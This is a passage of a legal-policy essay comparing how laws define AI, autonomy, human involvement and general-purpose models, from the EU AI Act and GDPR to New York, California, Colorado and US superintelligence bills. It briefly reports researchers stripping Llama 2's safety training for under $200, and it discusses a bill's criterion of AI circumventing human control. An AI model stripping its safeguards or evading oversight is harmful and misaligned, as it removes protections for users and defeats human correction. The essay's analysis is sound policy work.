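The Commission warns in its guidelines that the definition "should not be applied mechanically" and that no exhaustive list of systems is possible, so each system has to be assessed on its own characteristics. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

This is a fair answer to anyone who wants a formula. Linklaters, although critical, accepts that no clear line could separate a scientific AI model from an old arcade game, and that copyright law has long had a similar grey area between ideas and their expression. But the guidelines were supposed to help with the cases in between, and the reasons they give there are inconsistent. The Commission treats many years of use as one sign that a system does only basic data processing. The ICCL calls this irrelevant, and it is hard to see why a method's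 age would make it safer for loan applicants. Other practising lawyers were disappointed too. Matheson's *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an "AI system"* regrets that businesses did not get the legal certainty they had hoped for, and Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* criticises the lack of a practical approach.

Linklaters would have preferred a presumption that, for now, only certain technologies such as machine learning are AI. This would settle the arguments about expert systems and chess programs, and the Commission could update it. The presumption would still have to specify whether logistic regression counts as machine learning, as the Council's draft did.

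### Does a wide definition do any harm?

Defenders of Article 3(1) can reuse Schuett's point about the 2021 draft that a weak definition matters less when other provisions decide who must comply. The Commission says that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no regulatory requirements under the Act, because the main duties apply only to prohibited practices, high-risk systems and a few situations that require transparency. Linklaters adds that the technology behind the heavily regulated uses will often be sophisticated enough to clearly count as AI.

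This is a convincing answer to Glauner. Classifying a program that computes a mean as AI adds few legal duties. Every provider and deployer of an AI system must support their staff's understanding of AI, but in 2026 the EU softened this duty so that firms need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The wide definition could cause more problems if other laws borrowed it for stricter purposes, as a proposed directive on AI liability would have done.

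This defence does not address systems that the definition wrongly excludes. A system outside Article 3(1) escapes the high-risk rules however sensitive its use, and even simple technology can have sensitive uses, such as credit scoring. The Act's outright bans on some practices also apply only to AI systems, and breaching them can bring fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025). The exclusions therefore matter most in the uses that the Act treats most seriously. A legislature that relies on listed uses to limit the burden has little reason to add doubtful exclusions to its general definition.

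### The definition in 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changes one existing definition in Article 3, that of a "safety component", and adds two for categories of smaller companies. The EU also postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027, which gives lenders more time to find out whether their scorecards are AI systems.

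Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in April that the Act covers AI agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*, 2026). The Commission gives a fuller answer in an online FAQ, which it had updated by May, according to ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission explains that the law does not define "AI agent" but that the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents". It calls its views on agents preliminary.

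Its reasoning makes little use of autonomy. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it has some form of interface. So even the software that people most readily call autonomous comes under the Act for reasons that would apply equally to a simple chatbot.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system but are not necessarily high-risk, since that depends largely on their intended use. An agent that books holidays and one that ranks job applicants may be equally autonomous, but only the second does something on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses, and a disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough on its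 own.

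## Laws that apply only when no human is in charge

Many laws use a stricter test of autonomy than the EU AI Act's. They apply only when a machine, rather than a person, makes a decision or drives a car. Inspectors can apply this test more easily than an abstract definition of autonomy, because they can ask who turned down the loan or who was watching the road. However, it also makes it easier to avoid the law in the way Weitzel described, by having a person approve the recommendations of an unchanged machine.

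Whether adding a person reduces the risk depends on what that person does. A loan officer who reads the file and sometimes overrules the software protects applicants from some of its mistakes, while one who approves every recommendation does not. Under some wordings, having either officer would take the lender outside the law.

### "Solely" automated decisions in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A firm may make such decisions if a contract with the person requires them, if legislation authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the law requires safeguards, which normally include a right to have a human intervene.

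Read literally, the word "solely" in Article 22 excludes any decision to which a human contributes. In their 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities warned firms that they cannot escape the article by fabricating human involvement, and required oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. But in the first Article 22 case to reach the EU Court of Justice, one company ran the automated system and another employed the human.

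SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends this score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

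The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), rejected that defence. The ruling, usually known as *SCHUFA*, takes the three conditions of Article 22 in turn:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
- Processing must be solely automated. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was.
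- The effect must be significant. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

The score therefore played a "determining role", and calculating it was itself an automated decision.

The court supported this by arguing that splitting the work between two companies would otherwise leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, because it had decided nothing. The bank could not explain the score either, even if its refusal fell under Article 22, because a bank generally does not know how the agency arrived at it.

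The judges placed the decision at an earlier point, where no human was present, so they did not have to settle how much a loan officer must do before human involvement counts. This works well against credit agencies, but it depends on how lenders behave. As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the score became a decision because of a factual finding about the banks. Bristows' *Who is making the automated decisions* adds that the score might fall outside Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on other factors, and that firms have little guidance on how much reliance is too much. A credit agency's duties can therefore depend on what its customers do with its scores, which the agency may not be able to observe.

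### New York City's hiring law

After its task force failed to agree on a definition of automated decision systems, New York City regulated a narrower group of them. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring and promotion. An employer must hire an independent auditor each year to check the tool for race and gender bias. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law does not forbid using a tool that turns out to be biased.

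The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted rules that narrow "substantially assist", which sounds much wider than "solely". A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. Oddly, a score that counts for 34% of the decision is covered if an interview and a work sample count for 33% each, but a score that counts for 45% is not covered if the interview also counts for 45%.

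In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and look for the required documents from 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

The researchers explain why nobody can tell how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking or avoiding the law. An employer in this group might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have completed an audit and kept the results private, or posted them where the students didn't find them. It might have sent its notices by email. Or it might have decided, in some cases correctly, that the law didn't cover its tool. The term "null compliance" in the paper's title describes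 this lack of public knowledge.

The study therefore gives no rate of avoidance, but it does show how the scope clause makes the law easy to avoid and avoidance hard to detect. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties because they describe its place in their hiring process differently. Outsiders can see neither the software nor the process, and the law offers no formal way to challenge an employer's view of whether it is covered.

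Employers also have a financial reason to conclude that the law does not apply to them. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit might help someone bring one. The audits divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so if a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employers treat 0.8 as a rough warning line, and nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above it. The tools with published audits may be fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private or concluded that the law did not apply.

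In a December 2025 audit, New York State's Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains that the department had trouble identifying violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits, the same obstacle the students met.

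*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports some figures from the audit. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. Enforcement relied on complaints, but the department received only two in two years. The auditors made 12 test calls to see whether a complaint would reach the right office, and three did. Part of the problem was careless review, which better wording in the law would not have fixed. The shortage of complaints is more closely related to the law's scope, since applicants will rarely complain about a tool if the employer has decided that the law doesn't require disclosing it.

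### California changes one word

California's privacy regulator had the same argument while writing its rules. In November 2024, its *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* proposed to cover technology that would replace human decision-making or "substantially facilitate" it. A tool met the second test if its output was a key factor in a person's decision.

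Businesses objected, and CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to limit the rules to decisions made without human involvement. Another comment argued that "automated decisionmaking" was a term of art from European privacy law that meant solely automated decisions. The agency did not accept that its powers were so limited, but in May 2025 it changed "facilitate" to "replace" in the draft. According to National Law Review, the agency expected this revised draft to cut the cost of the automated-decision rules by 83%, and its chair, Jennifer Urban, described the rules as "cut to the bone". The board adopted the rules in July 2025, and businesses must comply by January 2027.

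In the final version, a tool substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to decide "without human involvement". The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* sets out three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

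In comments summarised in the agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, consumer and worker advocates objected that "even glancing involvement" by a human would exempt a system. They said that businesses had used the same strategy to get around New York's law, and cited research showing that people rely too much on automated recommendations. Some commenters proposed that reviewers should need "sufficient authority, resources, and time", so that giving one person thousands of files would not count as review.

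The agency replied that a business cannot "self-certify out of coverage", and that analysing an output already includes giving it the necessary time and resources. It also rejected a business request to let a trained reviewer examine outputs only when appropriate, rather than every one.

The text favors the agency's argument about cursory human involvement. A clerk who approves a list without opening the files fails at least one of the three requirements, so the employer remains covered. But the advocates are right about a harder case, in which a conscientious reviewer can meet all three requirements and still follow the score nearly every time. The draft covered that employer because the score was a key factor, but the final rules do not. The agency's assurance about time and resources is also weaker than the amendment would have been, because it appears in a reply to comments rather than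 in the rule.

The draft exempted calculators, spreadsheets and similar tools, but warned that using spreadsheet formulas to choose which employees to fire would still be covered. The agency dropped that example from the final text but still exempts these tools only if they do not replace human decision-making. The revision did not reopen the argument about spreadsheets that had troubled New York's task force.

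### Colorado makes human review a duty

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 had a wider test. It would have covered any AI system that made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a mortgage. A factor was substantial if it helped in the decision and was capable of altering the outcome, so the law would still have applied to an employer who had a person carefully review the system's output.

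The act never applied to anyone. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in court. In April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement. The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*).

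The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that businesses use to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Under the old act, it was enough that the output could alter the outcome. An actual effect will be harder to prove in a single case.

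The new law still applies when a human is involved, and it makes human review one of the business's duties. A person who loses a job or a loan through a covered decision can ask for "meaningful human review", and the business must provide it as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, training in how to review it, and enough information to understand what the output is for and what mainly produced it. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence and not "default to the system output". A business that provides a sham review breaks the law. Under a clause like California's, a business that relies on a sham review is still covered in principle, but somebody first has to discover that the review was a sham.

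The Colorado law also has a gap, because it excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. An employer could replace a program that scores applicants with one that writes a paragraph about each, then reasonably argue that the law no longer applied, even though a flattering paragraph can influence a recruiter as much as a high score.

### The same recruiter under five tests

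In each row below, the same program scores job applicants and only the recruiter's behaviour changes, which makes the differences easiest to see.

| What the recruiter does | GDPR after *SCHUFA* | New York City | California draft | California final | Colorado 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the program rejects low scores | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Approves every result unread | Probably covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
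| Reads each file, but the score counts most | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Reads each file and gives the score the same weight as the interview | Probably not covered | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered | Covered if the score affects the outcome |

Under all five tests, the law probably still applies when a recruiter approves everything unread, so on paper a human who is in charge only in name doesn't end coverage. In practice, the recruiter in the second row will say he belongs in the third or fourth, and only the employer's internal records could show otherwise.

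### Uber's test cars

Laws on self-driving cars apply a similar test to driving instead of decisions. California's Vehicle Code defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". The definition excludes driver aids, such as lane keeping, that cannot do this. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to test autonomous vehicles on public roads.

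On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without a permit to test autonomous vehicles. An employee sat behind the wheel of each car, ready to take over. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the programme, argued that the rules covered cars that can drive without someone controlling or monitoring them, and that Uber's cars could not yet do that. He compared them to Teslas with Autopilot, which needed no permit.

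Uber's argument relied on an ambiguity in "capability". Its cars could steer, brake and change lanes with nobody touching the controls, but they could not safely drive unmonitored, so whether they were capable of doing so depended on whether capability included safety. If Uber's reading had been correct, the permit system would have made little sense, because California's testing rules at the time required a trained driver in the seat who could take over. Every company that followed those rules would have been testing cars that were not autonomous.

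The same day, the department told Uber to stop until it had a permit and threatened legal action. Twenty other companies already had permits. Uber refused. A week later the department revoked the registrations of Uber's sixteen cars, and the company moved them to Arizona. Uber returned in March 2017 with a permit.

The regulator won quickly because it could use another power and did not need a court to interpret the definition. The cars' later history also shows the limits of relying on a human monitor. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators inadequately and for doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works without their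 help.

### Levels of driving automation and Tesla

Regulators have since come to rely on a scale published by SAE International, an association of engineers, in its standard J3016.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who must cope if the system cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system share it | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
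| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | System | System | System, within set conditions such as one city |
| 5 | System | System | System, wherever a person could drive |

The important boundary for the law is between levels 2 and 3, where responsibility for watching the road passes from the driver to the system. California's testing rules have applied to levels 3 to 5 since 2018.

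An inspector cannot tell a level 2 car from a level 4 car by watching it drive, because both may take the same corner in the same way. The difference is whether the manufacturer expects the driver to be watching. Under J3016, the manufacturer therefore assigns the level according to its design intent, and nobody measures it. This approach usefully makes clear that a level 4 prototype stays at level 4 when a test driver sits in it, which refutes Uber's argument. But it also lets a company largely choose its legal category by stating what its product is for.

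Tesla classifies the driving software it sells to customers, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), as level 2. The software handles city streets, junctions and traffic lights, but the driver must keep watching. In late 2020 Tesla told California's regulator that the feature for city streets was level 2 and would remain so when released to the general public. Customers could therefore use unfinished versions on public roads without the permits, trained test drivers and crash reports that the state requires for testing autonomous vehicles.

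William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, objected that Tesla's design intent was plainly something else. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had promised for years that the same cars would drive themselves. In Widen and Koopman's view, this made the software a level 4 prototype and the customers its test drivers. Tesla could answer that its plans for a future product do not change what the current one can safely do. J3016 does not specify which statements should count when a company tells customers one thing and regulators another.

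In January 2022 the department told Tesla that it was reconsidering its position, but its most visible action concerned advertising. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled buyers, and threatened a thirty-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars. It dropped the threat in February 2026, after Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. Tesla had to change its marketing, but the software stayed at level 2.

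Tesla was running taxis in two states. In the San Francisco area, a driver sat behind the wheel and the company operated under an ordinary permit for hired cars. In Austin, Texas, it started in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began removing the employee from some cars. Closely related software was therefore a driver aid in California and the driver in Texas, depending on who was in the car.

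### Autonomous weapons

Governments have disagreed in the same way about weapons during 13 years of United Nations talks in Geneva. United States policy treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator, which could include some air defences already in service. In 2018 China proposed a much narrower category, limited to weapons that act without human control from start to finish, that nobody can switch off, that kill indiscriminately and that keep learning by themselves. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a government could support a ban on it without giving anything up. On 21 November 2026 the governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to write a text. They left undecided whether the rules will be legally binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances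 autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The agreement also did not settle which weapons the rules will cover.

### Making human involvement harder to fake

A drafter who wants to keep a human-involvement test can define involvement by what the person can do and actually does. Such definitions usually start with authority to overrule the machine, which both California and Colorado require. Authority on paper may not be enough. A recruiter who has to write a justification for every disagreement with the machine, but none for agreeing, saves time by agreeing.

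The time a reviewer spends is the easiest condition to check, but the rules mostly leave it out. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months using an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account of how its system worked. Each rejection had a doctor's name on it, and the doctors had the authority and training to decide otherwise, but nobody can review a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. A rule could require firms to log how long reviewers spend, so that inspectors can spot implausible times. A fixed minimum would be too long for some files and too short for others.

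Reviewers also need information that does not come from the machine. The bank in *SCHUFA* received a score without reasons, so its staff could ignore the score but could hardly find a mistake in it. Colorado's wording addresses this by requiring that reviewers look at the primary evidence and be able to learn the main factors behind the output.

Records of how often people disagree with the machine can show whether the other conditions are working, but the rate alone is not enough. Suppose a program recommends rejecting 1,000 applicants and the reviewers overrule it 10 times, or 1%. Either the program is very good or the reviewers are following it, and an inspector who saw only the 1% could not tell which. To find out, the firm could give reviewers 200 of the same files without the recommendation. If they would have accepted 30 of those applicants, or 15%, most of their disagreement disappears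 when they see the recommendation. A firm that expected to be judged on the overrule rate alone could also tell its staff to overrule a few unimportant cases every week.

Colorado requires businesses that use covered technology to keep records for three years, though its list of examples does not mention disagreement rates. The problem is bigger where human involvement decides whether the law applies, as in California. Firms outside the law have no duty to keep records, so the firms that claim to be outside it lack the records that would show whether the human involvement was real. Legislators can address this by exempting a firm from the main duties on the basis of human review only if it logs the reviews, keeps the logs and shows them to the regulator on request.

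## General purpose, general intelligence and superintelligence

New York's hiring law and Colorado's AI law cover tools based on the decisions they help make. A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT can help with thousands of tasks, and its users decide which. Legislators who wanted to cover the model itself needed another criterion, and the EU chose generality. Some American bills refer instead to "superintelligence". For several years, Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a contract whose terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

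### A law built on intended purpose

The 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified systems as high-risk largely by their "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Many of the provider's duties also depended on this purpose. For example, the training data had to suit the people on whom customers would use the system.

The proposal did not mention general-purpose systems, and its rules worked poorly for them. Suppose one company trains a language model and another firm builds a recruitment tool on it. The model is not high-risk when the first company sells it, because that company never intended it for recruitment. The second firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system by giving the model that purpose. It then has to document training data it has never seen and correct biases in a model it may be unable to retrain.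 The bank in the *SCHUFA* case similarly could not explain a score that another company had calculated. A large buyer might be able to secure the information it needs by contract, but a small one has little bargaining power against the few companies that develop such models.

### From disclaimers to Article 3(63)

The Council of the EU dealt with the problem first. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired it, proposed that selling a general-purpose system should not by itself bring a provider under the Act. France, the next chair, took the opposite position. By December 2022 the member states had agreed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk purposes, and to let the Commission work out the details later.

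However, a provider could escape these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and did not have sufficient reason to expect misuse. The Council's definition also relied on the provider's intentions. It covered systems intended to perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition and translation, so a program that only translated could have counted as general-purpose.

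OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted this position. A line in the instructions would be unlikely to stop a manager from pasting two CVs into a chatbot and asking which applicant was better.

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed to regulate the underlying models directly. It called them "foundation models", a term Stanford University researchers introduced in 2021, and defined them as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks whatever their customers did with the models, so a disclaimer would no longer have exempted them. But the same duties would have applied to a start-up's small foundation model and to the most powerful one.

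France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023, when negotiations were nearly over. In a joint paper they argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two start-ups that developed such models, had lobbied against binding rules.

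The three governments had commercial reasons for their position, but their argument is reasonable. Schuett also rates triggers based on use as the best at excluding harmless systems. However, regulating by use leaves the recruitment firm responsible for defects that only the model's developer can fix. A defect in a widely used model also reaches every product built on it.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 and replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". Providers of these models must document them, give information to the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Only providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The deal gave Parliament rules for models but kept duties light for most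 developers as a concession to the three governments.

### What "significant generality" leaves undecided

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and that other developers can build into a variety of products. The definition applies however the provider releases the model, but it excludes models still in research, development or prototyping.

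Applying this definition requires counting tasks. Translating among a hundred languages could be one task, or 9,900 if each direction between two languages counts separately. "Competently" also needs a standard, which could be the work of a professional, the work of a typical adult, or anything good enough to be useful. The definition does not specify whether to count tasks that a model can do only after more training, which could add many tasks for a large model.

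Recital 98 treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and has learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which usually means predicting missing parts of the data. But size is a poor guide to generality. ESM-2, which Meta released in 2022, has up to 15 billion parameters, but it learned by filling in gaps in protein sequences and cannot write text. Read literally, the recital still makes it a general-purpose model.

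### The Commission's 10^23 criterion

The European Commission decided that it could not list the precise characteristics of a general-purpose model, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) instead set an "indicative criterion" that is easier to measure. A model meets it if it was trained using more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate either language (as text or speech) or images or video from text.

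The second part is there because these kinds of output are flexible. A person can ask for almost anything in words, and the European Commission reasons that a model that answers in words or pictures can perform many distinct tasks.

The Commission had first suggested 10^22 FLOP, in a consultation paper that April. The law firm Freshfields points out that fewer models will meet the higher figure, but The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models with that much training compute, and another 126 that might have it.

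Developers can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the model afterwards takes about four more per parameter. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token.

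At the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a model with a billion parameters could be trained on about 17 trillion tokens (10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9)). The Commission describes the threshold as the amount of compute that developers typically use for a billion-parameter model and a large dataset. That is a generous estimate, because it allows 17,000 tokens per parameter. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. At that ratio, a billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 800 times less than the threshold. Developers now train small models on far more data than that because small models are cheap to run, but only some of these models reach 17 trillion tokens.

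The formula gives these results for four well-known language models:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Llama 2 7B (Meta, 2023) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | No |
| Llama 2 13B (Meta, 2023) | 13 billion | 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Qwen3 1.7B (Alibaba, 2025) | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | Yes |

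The two Llama models have similar capabilities, though one is somewhat better, and the threshold falls between them. The smaller one is also close enough to the threshold for estimation error to matter. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that estimates must be accurate to within 30%, and 8.4 × 10^22 plus 30% is 1.1 × 10^23, which is over the threshold. The Qwen model is small enough to run on a phone, yet its training took more compute than GPT-3's. All four models came out before the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the EU market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

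The criterion has exceptions in both directions. A model above the threshold does not count as general-purpose if it lacks significant generality. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* lists some of the Commission's examples, including models trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather. A model below the threshold can still count if it is general enough, so the smaller Llama model might qualify.

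### The one-third rule

Thousands of firms adapt other companies' models by training them a little more, which is called fine-tuning. If each adaptation created a new general-purpose model, each of these firms would be a provider. The Commission therefore treats a firm as a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

If the firm adjusts every parameter, the parameter count is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so the rule amounts to training on a third as many tokens as the original model. For either Llama model in the table, that is about 670 billion tokens, far more than most fine-tuning projects use.

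A firm often cannot find out how much compute the original model took to train. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, it may then use a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model carries systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it does not.

A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes. The rule doesn't apply to the original developer. According to Orrick, no matter how much more that company trains its model, the Commission treats the result as the same model at a later stage of its lifecycle.

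The Commission wants to identify significant changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, but compute is a weak proxy for them. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2's chat models for less than $200. The models then helped with requests they had previously refused, but the compute used was a minute fraction of the one-third threshold. By contrast, a company that trained the same model on a trillion more tokens to improve its Finnish would become a provider. The rule protects small firms from paperwork, which was its main purpose, but it was never likely to cover the dangerous modifications.

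### Does the threshold solve the problem?

The compute criterion gives most developers a clear answer. A company with a chatbot trained on 10^25 FLOP cannot seriously argue that its model is not general-purpose, and a student who trains a small model on a laptop need not worry that it is. The criterion also does well on two of the three questions added to Schuett's list. Two engineers with the same records should get roughly the same compute figure, and a developer can estimate it before training begins.

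For the remaining models, the dispute is now over "significant generality". Both exceptions depend on this term, which the Commission still has not defined, as Technology's Legal Edge points out. The threshold also has a weaker legal effect than it had in the draft, which would have presumed that a model meeting it was general-purpose unless the provider showed otherwise. Orrick observes that the final guidelines no longer mention this presumption. Developers above the threshold therefore have no clear burden of proof, and falling below it does not guarantee that a model will not be treated as general-purpose. The guidelines also do not bind the courts.

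Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, is a hard case. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so its training compute under the formula is about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. It produces DNA sequences instead of language, so it does not meet the criterion. Biologists can use it for distinct tasks in species from bacteria to humans, such as predicting whether a mutation is harmful and designing new genetic sequences. Whether this is "significant generality" depends on whether biology counts as one field or many. The Commission's examples of chess and weather models suggest that biology would count as one.

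Whether a model counts as general-purpose affects more than paperwork, because only general-purpose models can be classified as having systemic risk under the Act. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data, as a precaution against misuse. If another developer trained the model on those viruses, it might become more dangerous than many chatbots, but it would be no more general. Generality is therefore a poor criterion for a legislature concerned mainly with dangerous abilities, even if it can be measured well.

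### Superintelligence in American bills

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all of the following characteristics:

- It can enable software or a device to work "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
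- It can enable them to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It can enable them to "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change their own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", posing grave risks to humanity.

The strongest models of late 2026 arguably meet the first condition, because they can often finish, without help, software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But it is unclear whether a day counts as a "long stretch".

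The second condition depends on which humans the evaluator chooses for comparison. If a model beats the typical adult on 80 of 100 mental tasks but the best specialists on only 30, it passes by the first comparison and fails by the second. The bill does not specify which to use. The phrase "domains or tasks" is also ambiguous. If 60 of the 100 tasks came from four of ten domains, such as programming and mathematics, a model that succeeded at only those 60 would match people on most tasks but not in most domains.

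The third condition has so many qualifications that it seems hard for a developer to disprove or a prosecutor to prove. The AI need only "potentially" have a capacity that "could plausibly" defeat oversight. A determined lawyer could probably argue that Claude's work on its successors fits that wording. But the change must also pose "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity", and experts disagree about those risks.

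The best current models may already be superintelligent under a generous reading of the bill, but none is under a strict reading. Either way, the bar is lower than the name suggests. Superintelligence usually means something that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, as an AI executive puts it in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). A system that matches people at most tasks is closer to what researchers call AGI.

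None of this would do much harm, because the bill's duties apply to developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not those systems meet the definition. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They could not release a system until they complied, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The word "superintelligence" appears only in the programme's tasks. Officials would help Congress judge whether AI might reach it, and would draw up options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". They can usefully study that possibility without agreeing on exactly what counts as superintelligence.

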